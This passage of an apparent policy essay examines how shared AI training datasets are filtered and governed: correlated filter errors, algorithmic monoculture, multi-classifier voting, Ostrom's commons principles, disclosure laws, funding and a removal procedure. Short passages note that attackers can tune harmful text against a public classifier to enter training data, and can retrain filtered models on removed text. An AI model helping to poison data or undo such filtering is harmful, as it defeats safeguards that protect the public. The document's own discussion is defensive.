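The calculation also assumed that separate filters make independent mistakes, but developers copy one another's filtering methods. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, describes a reproduction of the earlier RefinedWeb dataset. The web-filtering steps in *Olmo 3* "essentially follow" those of DCLM. They reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. The three teams each paid to run their own filters, though much of the filtering was the same.

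To add copying to the example, suppose that with probability *r* all ten filters make the same decision about a document, as if they were one filter, and otherwise decide independently. The chance that a harmful document reaches at least one model is then

0.05*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*)

and the chance that a harmless one is lost to all ten is about 0.05*r*.

| *r* | Harmful document reaches at least one model | Harmless document lost to all ten |
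|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Almost never |
| 0.25 | 31% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

As copying increases, separate filtering produces the same results as shared filtering, but the developers still pay for ten runs.

Nobody has measured *r* for real filters, but several comparisons give some idea of how much filters overlap. Su and colleagues ran two popular quality classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, on one Common Crawl snapshot. Between them, the classifiers rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but they agreed on only 10.1% of these. Another 35.4% passed only FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so no model would train on them if every developer used DCLM's. By contrast, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that another pair of quality filters largely agreed on the best and worst documents.

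Stranisci and Hardmeier compared toxicity classifiers that different teams had used for different models and datasets. The one used for Dolma flagged 2,649 sentences, and the one used for the Pile flagged only 35.8% of those. Perspective flagged 459, and the Pile's classifier also flagged about 90% of them. Developers who choose different tools can therefore end up with quite different data, or one may remove most of what another removes and more.

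These figures measure agreement, which doesn't have to come from shared mistakes, since two perfect filters would always agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if neither influenced the other. Similarly, most toxicity classifiers have difficulty classifying a page that quotes a slur to condemn it. Ten teams working independently might all delete that page, and its author would lose just as much as if the teams had copied each other.

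Language models may make filters more alike, because many developers now use them to label examples of harmful text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much such overlap reduces the value of asking several models. With *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

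*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts from copies of the same model, with a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68, are equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasts. Forecasting differs from filtering, so the figures may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that ten filters give independent results.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can cause losses even when nothing unusual happens.

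In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, its first choice may still be available, and under the model's assumptions this person is better on average than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any accuracy of the firms' evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither did.

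Dataset developers face a similar temptation, since each can save money by adopting the best public filter, even if filters then stop varying. But the proof doesn't apply to them, because it depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person, and two models can learn from the same page.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what happens to the people being judged. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

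*H* = P(all systems fail the person) / (P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …)

If two filters each wrongly remove 5% of harmless pages, *H* is 1 when the filters are independent and 0.05 / 0.05², or 20, when they are identical.

Researchers trained models to make predictions from German credit records and US census data. Some sets of models trained on the same people's records, and others on separate random samples from the same source. Models that shared records generally made errors on more of the same people, although their average error rates were nearly identical. A maintainer who compared only average test scores would therefore miss this overlap. The results were less clear when models shared a pretrained model instead. On pictures of celebrities, the errors of models built on CLIP overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. None of these experiments tested shared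 filters.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that sharing an algorithm does not leave more people unemployed, because the number of jobs stays the same. This reply is weaker for datasets, since ten models can all train on the same pages and leave out the rest. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes in such cases, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

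They expect competition to limit the damage, since an awards show that always copied the others would lose its audience. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that the loss is limited in its model of a hiring market. Competition has a similar effect on datasets. Su and colleagues combined three quality classifiers and kept 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 11% for DCLM's classifier alone, without lowering average test scores. But this competition rewards developers for finding text that improves test scores, so they have little reason to keep pages in a dialect that the tests don't cover.

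Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared system may stop learning about whatever it rejects. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had worked better so far. Separate groups that learned only from their own results gathered enough evidence to identify the better option more often than a single group that shared all its results. Similarly, if every developer deletes the same abusive posts, nobody will find out whether models would have been better with some of them. Li and colleagues could run their 4chan experiment only because someone had kept the posts. This is a good argument for developers treating toxic text in different ways, but not for keeping illegal images.

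### Combining several filters upstream

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many separate judgements into one shared system. In their hiring simulations, firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all relied on a single estimate.

A maintainer could do the same by running several classifiers before publishing the dataset. If three independent classifiers each have the 5% error rates from the earlier example, the results depend on how many have to flag a document before the maintainer removes it:

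| Remove a document if | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| A single classifier flags it | 5% | 5% |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 14.3% | 0.01% |

The two-vote rule reduces both errors, and the chance that a harmful document reaches any of the ten models falls to 0.7%. Three runs of equal size would take 8,640 processor-hours, compared with 28,800 for ten developers filtering separately.

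The gain would be smaller in practice because classifiers share some of their mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless someone aims for it. A maintainer would need to choose classifiers trained on different examples, preferably labeled by different people.

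Existing projects have mostly combined classifiers to catch more harmful content. Maini and colleagues gave each page the higher of two safety scores. Friedrich and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a picture only if four classifiers all rated it safe. It removed 14.7% of the pictures that one classifier had rated safe, and reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 13.6%. The benefit was modest for so many extra deletions, although the stricter filter did not have to remove text about particular groups of people, where losses would matter more.

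Combined filters may also be harder to trick. Someone who wants harmful text to enter training datasets can test drafts against a public classifier until one passes. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar problem in hiring, where candidates can game a single test more easily than several. Getting past several classifiers at once would probably require changing the text more.

### Returning to the unfiltered source

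In the example so far, all ten developers accept the filtered dataset. If one instead uses the original without cleaning it, every harmful document reaches a model, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 100%. If that developer applies its own independent filter with the same 5% error rate, the chance is only 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

The maintainer can't know in advance who will refuse. If each developer has a 5% chance of returning to the unfiltered source, the chance that at least one does is again 40%. The shared filter can also miss documents, which brings the total chance of a leak to 43%, slightly worse than with ten independent filters and no refusals. For harms that a single model can cause, upstream filtering works well only if nearly everyone uses it or the unfiltered source is hard to get.

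Some developers, such as a team building an abuse detector, have good reasons to refuse the filtered dataset. A stricter filter gives more developers a reason to go back to the original, so if the filter is too strict, more of them may end up training on the harmful content it was meant to remove.

Someone trying to get around the filter can download a filtered model and train it further on the missing text, instead of training a new model from the original data. This took very little text in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training for much longer.

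Publishing a filtered dataset can make the removed text easier to find, because anyone with the original can compare the two versions. A developer who filters privately and publishes neither the filtered dataset nor a list of deletions does not reveal what was removed. This secrecy is an advantage of separate filtering for dual-use text, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the filter for mistakes.

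The maintainers of a biology corpus could withdraw the original, as LAION did, but this would achieve little if most of the same pages remained in Common Crawl.

Further training can also unintentionally weaken the benefit of upstream filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest image model further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers judged safe. The share of its outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because the model had become better at making realistic images of any kind. It was still safer than models that received the same extra training after starting with unsafe pictures, but a developer who tested only the original model would have missed the change.

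## Who decides, who can object and who pays

Ostrom's eight principles are a way to compare how much say in decisions the maintainers in these cases gave to developers and to the people whose words or pictures they collected.

Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to AI more broadly. He pairs each one with five resources that people might hold in common: data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as test sets. He rates how well existing institutions cover each of the 40 combinations. He calls his ratings a map rather than a measurement, and the same applies to the table below, which rates individual datasets.

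"Yes" means that an arrangement exists, "partly" that it is weak or exists mainly on paper, and "no" that none is known. The ratings cover LAION-5B before and after its repair, and the first version of The Stack. *Deep Ignorance* is not included because EleutherAI published no filtered corpus for others to share.

| Dataset | Clear boundaries | Fitting rules, fair contributions | Say in the rules | Monitoring | Graduated penalties | Settling disputes | Freedom to organise | Nested units |
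|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| C4 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| LAION-5B (2022) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| CommonPool | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| ROOTS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
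| The Stack | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| RedPajama-V2 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenGenome | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

ROOTS does best, but BigScience's governance ended with the project, and nobody remained to act on complaints. The datasets differ little on freedom to organise, because governments have rarely stopped anyone from running one. LAION is rated only "partly" on this because the law barred it from viewing the images it most needed to check.

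Garrido-Merchán rates data as the most evenly developed of his five resources. His rating draws on arrangements that hardly feature in these cases, which is why it may seem at odds with so many noes. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to manage people's data in their interest. A data cooperative belongs to the people whose data it holds, much as a credit union belongs to its savers. People whose data is scraped from the web never joined an arrangement like these, and most don't know they are in the dataset.

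### Where the datasets differ

Boundaries on who can use a shared dataset matter mainly because maintainers can't warn users they don't know about. Re-LAION-5B and The Stack ask users to identify themselves and accept conditions, while anyone can download C4 anonymously.

A clear boundary need not restrict access, though. Garrido-Merchán's example is Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that volunteers chose to contribute and place in the public domain, where anyone may use them. He contrasts this with LAION-5B, which was open but lacked the monitoring and penalties that he thinks a real commons needs.

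People outside the core team had more influence over ROOTS than over the other datasets, because any three fluent speakers could add a language and choose its sources. BigCode asked programmers what they thought of The Stack but made the decisions itself. Most of the other teams set their own rules, sometimes with expert advice, as OpenGenome's team did.

The monitoring column leaves out audits such as Thiel's because the maintainers had not arranged them and had no duty to respond. Yet outside auditors found the worst problems. Farmers who share a canal can see when a neighbour takes water out of turn, but finding a passport among 12.8 billion images takes a deliberate search.

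None of the datasets has graduated penalties. Garrido-Merchán found the same weakness in most shared AI projects, which can only exclude someone who breaks the rules. The maintainers of The Stack could have first reminded users who had not updated, then named them publicly, and finally refused them later versions. Refusing later versions only works if users want them, so the maintainers of a dataset that never changes have little to withhold from someone who already has a copy.

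Programmers can opt out of The Stack in two clicks, but publishers' requests for Common Crawl to delete articles have taken several years. Even the better procedures mostly serve people who want something removed. For example, the owner of a fishing-lure site that DCLM's classifier rejected has no obvious way to get it reinstated.

### People who don't use the dataset

A more basic problem with the commons model is that the people a dataset harms are mostly not its users. They include job applicants whose data is in CommonPool, authors, and potential victims of a weapon built using a model. Ostrom's fishers and farmers, by contrast, had a reason to manage their resource well because they suffered when they managed it badly.

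Suppose ten developers share an image dataset. A stricter privacy filter would make their models slightly worse, a loss of 2 units for each developer, but it would spare the people in the pictures 100 units of harm. The net gain would be 80 units. If only the developers vote, and each follows their own interest, they will all reject the filter, however well they govern themselves.

Ostrom's principles are ambiguous about whether people whose data is in a dataset have a say in its rules. In Garrido-Merchán's wording, the people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, which could include a woman whose résumé is in the dataset. But the monitors answer to the resource's users, and the users or their officials impose the penalties.

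Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, reviewed the literature on data commons and made a similar criticism. Ostrom's framework covers how to run a commons but leaves its purpose to the community. They argue that economic models of data as a good can only help to supply more or better data. If the aim is to protect privacy, privacy is the resource to maintain, and the dataset is only one of the things that affect it.

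*Data commons* (Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) disputes an argument that personal data is like a fishery because overuse degrades it. The paper replies that overuse damages people's privacy, or their trust in digital systems, rather than the data itself. By the same reasoning, the maintainers of CommonPool could document it perfectly and share the work fairly while still exposing everyone in it. The paper adds that talking about "data" tends to turn social and political problems into technical ones.

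One remedy is to give affected groups seats on the body that makes the rules. BigScience's planned organisation would have represented rights holders and taken advice from advocacy groups. The EU has a mixed body, the AI Act Advisory Forum, though it only gives advice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum elected two co-chairs in November, one from a civil society group to represent non-commercial views and one from an analytics company to represent commercial ones.

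Seats are easiest to fill where an organisation already represents the people concerned, as child-protection groups and publishers' associations do. Purtova and van Maanen doubt that this can work for groups that exist only because of how someone processed their data. Such groups change constantly, and their members may not know they belong to one. An example is the job applicants in CommonPool, who are grouped together only because a crawler collected their résumés.

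The powers that come with a seat also matter. A veto protects people from a rule that would weaken a filter, but it doesn't help if the harmful material is already in the dataset and the other members prefer to leave it there. In that case, their representatives would need the right to demand a review and get a decision by a fixed date.

Outside auditors can protect people who have no representative. Hong's team found job applicants who had never complained, and Dodge's team found whole groups of writers whom C4's word list had disadvantaged. But auditors choose their own subjects and can inspect only the datasets they can get. They would protect people more reliably if someone paid for regular audits and maintainers had to respond publicly to the findings.

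The other remedy is public regulation. Purtova and van Maanen think self-organised groups should not have to make up for the state's failures, especially where fundamental rights are at stake. They point out that one of Ostrom's first studies was of a local community managing a water basin, a job that environmental law does in Europe. They also warn that calling something a commons can make harmful practices look respectable.

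This seems right for illegal images and basic privacy rights, which should not depend on a vote among developers. But the law has gaps, such as the European regulators' silence on organisations that only supply data. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a new tool through which anyone can report a suspected violation to the EU's AI Office. The tool covers matters under the office's sole authority, such as the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A complaint about a dataset's maintainers would usually have to go elsewhere.

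Regulation is also a poor way to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how many harmless pages to lose when removing abusive ones. Maintainers will still have to make those choices, but they could consult more people first.

### What happened when Creative Commons asked

In October 2023, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most widely used open licences, asked participants at its annual summit in Mexico City how it should respond to AI training on works under its licences. They voted on short statements in Pol.is, a program that groups people who vote alike, and could add their own.

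Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports that 25 people cast 604 votes. Everyone rejected the idea that the organisation should stay out of AI policy, but they agreed on little else. Nine people wanted as much oversight as possible, including political lobbying. Eight cared most about protecting traditional knowledge and sharing the profits of AI. Four wanted Creative Commons to stick to what it already did well and supported noncommercial training in the public interest. The organisation acknowledged that the sample was too small to represent its community, which had over 22,000 members on its chat server alone.

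A separate workshop at the same summit produced seven principles for regulating AI, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* credits them to the assembly. Open Future and its partners then put the principles to a wider group online in February and March 2024. Hong and Tarkowski (2024), in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, report the results from 265 voters:

| Statement | Agreed |
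|---|---|
| People must be able to study existing works to create new ones | 95% |
| AI's effects on other rights, such as data protection, need attention | 90% |
| Creators need ways to express preferences about AI training | 83% |
| AI developers must share the benefits with contributors to the commons | 77% |
| Communities should be able to authorise or refuse training on traditional knowledge | 61% |
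| The law must allow noncommercial training in the public interest | 48% |

The last result is striking because supporters of open knowledge have long campaigned for such exceptions. About a third of voters were unsure. In addition, 72% rejected the view that any restriction on sharing goes against the spirit of openness.

The software divided the voters into a majority who favoured intervention and a minority of 26% who were sceptical of regulation. Being an activist, a creator or the keeper of a collection made no significant difference to which group a voter was in, but expertise did. About half of self-described AI experts were in the sceptical group, compared with a fifth of those who said they understood AI on some level. A maintainer who consults only technical experts may therefore get a different answer from one who asks more widely.

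Both consultations reached people who already cared about open sharing, and nobody asked the people pictured in image datasets. In the second, only 13 participants came from Africa and 13 from Asia, and Hong and Tarkowski acknowledge that many people whose opinions matter were absent.

The consultations had some effect, but slowly. In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed CC signals, a way for holders of large datasets to state conditions for AI training, such as giving credit. Hundreds of people responded. Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* reports that many wanted an option to refuse training altogether, which the draft did not include. Others doubted that AI companies would honour a polite request. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons accepted the criticism that preferences without enforcement do not shift power, and said it would develop new tools. It met other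 open-knowledge groups in Chicago in November 2026 to work on the first legal tool, and plans to release a test version in early 2027, more than three years after the first vote.

A maintainer should consult people on the general rules and handle individual requests through a faster procedure. Three years may be acceptable for drafting a licence that people will use for decades, but it is far too long for a decision about somebody's medical records.

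### Disclosure laws and the missing list of users

A maintainer who removes content from a shared dataset also has to find out who has copies of the old version. Laws that require developers to disclose their training data could help, although legislators wrote them mainly for people other than maintainers.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU, including open-source models, must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used and describe how they dealt with illegal content. Companies that scraped the web must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

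The maintainers of The Stack could search these summaries for its name, write to each developer about the latest removals, and ask which version they had used. They would still miss many users. The summaries don't cover people who never release a model, and a developer might name a dataset derived from The Stack without mentioning The Stack itself. The notice doesn't require developers to reveal the exact mix of sources. Because a summary accompanies a finished model, a warning may come too late to affect that model and only help with the next one.

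An individual would learn less, because the summary doesn't list particular works or pages. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a site that the summary doesn't name.

Early compliance was poor. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but by 12 January 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five summaries, none from a major provider. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty at that time.

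Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More summaries may have appeared since January, but providers have until August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the market before August 2025.

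California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. The disclosure about cleaning could be especially useful to maintainers, since it might show which developers filter a shared dataset again and which rely on the original filter. But the law requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own.

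### Four ways to pay

Someone has to pay the people who answer requests, check filters and contact users. In the earlier example, checking a dataset cost 30 and was worth 10 to each of ten developers. If each paid 3, each would gain 7 overall. But a developer who refused to pay while the others covered the cost would gain the full 10.

Donations don't prevent free riding, because users who give nothing get the same dataset. They also make maintainers dependent on donors, who for both Common Crawl and LAION-5B have included AI companies. Many small donors would be safer than a few large ones, but users seldom think about donating until something goes wrong.

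Public grants make maintainers less dependent on companies. BigScience trained BLOOM on a publicly funded supercomputer, and since 2024 the EU has offered some of its shared supercomputers for AI training. But these programmes mainly provide computing power, and maintainers are most short of people's time. Garrido-Merchán notes that administrators rather than users decide who gets access. Grants also end, and a new government may have other priorities. Companies that pay little tax in the country funding a dataset can still use it for free. Even so, 87% of voters in the 2024 assembly supported public investment in training datasets that communities manage as commons.

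A foundation can commit money for longer, and an endowment would let maintainers make unpopular decisions without losing next year's budget. The foundation's independence depends on where its money came from. Current AI, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments, combines money from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Google. This makes it harder for any one funder to control the work, but some of the funders also train models. A foundation doesn't end free-riding either, because it pays on everyone's behalf.

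A levy would require commercial users to contribute. No shared training dataset appears to have one, but many European countries charge a levy on devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money to rights holders. Legislators could exempt small companies and researchers, and charge the rest according to revenue. This would fit Ostrom's second principle better than the other three methods, because those who gain the most would pay the most.

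Whether such funding worked would depend on how it was raised and distributed. If developers paid for each dataset they disclosed, they would have a reason to disclose fewer, or to build their own from the same web pages. A levy on all large commercial providers would avoid that, though companies that use no shared data would object. Maintainers paid according to how many developers used their dataset might hesitate to adopt a strict filter that drove some developers away. An independent body could instead pay for specified work, such as audits and removals, but that would again raise the question of who should sit on its board.

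Garrido-Merchán discusses licences that require users to give something back, such as their improvements. A developer could return a list of near-duplicates or false positives instead of money. Nobody has worked out how to enforce such terms, but these lists would at least provide the checking that shared datasets lack.

### A procedure for removals

The cases suggest a procedure that any of these maintainers could adopt. Most of its steps come from something a maintainer did well or badly, but no maintainer is known to have combined them.

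1. The maintainer publishes the grounds for removal and what each one requires. A credible match with a known abuse image is enough for immediate removal. For personal data, people need only show that an entry is probably about them. A request to remove toxic or dual-use text has to consider what users would lose. Auditors and advocacy groups can file requests too, since they often find the problem first.
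2. The person making the request supplies a web address, a username or something else that identifies the entry. Nobody sends or opens a suspected abuse image. A child-protection organisation checks it. If the request is for a new filter, the maintainer tests it on a sample and publishes how much it would remove by dialect and by group.
3. The maintainer acknowledges the request within days and gives a date for the decision. If the possible harm is serious, new downloads leave out the entry in the meantime. Auditors with a serious finding warn the maintainer privately before they publish, which Stanford did not do early enough for LAION.
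4. Both sides can appeal to people who did not make the original decision, including someone from an affected group. Authors can also appeal if a filter removed their pages by mistake.
5. The maintainer releases numbered versions on a fixed schedule, with urgent removals sooner, and keeps a record so that a deleted entry does not return. If comparing two versions would lead people to dangerous or illegal material, the maintainer also removes enough harmless entries to hide it.
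6. Registered users receive a notice of each new version and confirm that they have installed it. Makers of derivative datasets pass the notice on. The maintainer searches published training summaries for other users, and stops giving new versions to those who repeatedly ignore the notices.

The workload need not be large. If a maintainer received 1,000 requests a year and each took half an hour, handling them would take about a quarter of one person's working time. The Stack received far fewer requests. The fifth step would cost Common Crawl much more, and it might reasonably begin with personal data and leave newspaper articles until later.

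The procedure needs some changes for dual-use research. Few people would ask for such papers to be removed, so the maintainer would have to appoint experts to search for them. A detailed public explanation of each decision could also point readers to the most dangerous papers, so the maintainer could publish only the number of removals and their general subjects, and let an outside panel see the rest. A virologist who found that an important paper was missing could still appeal to that panel.
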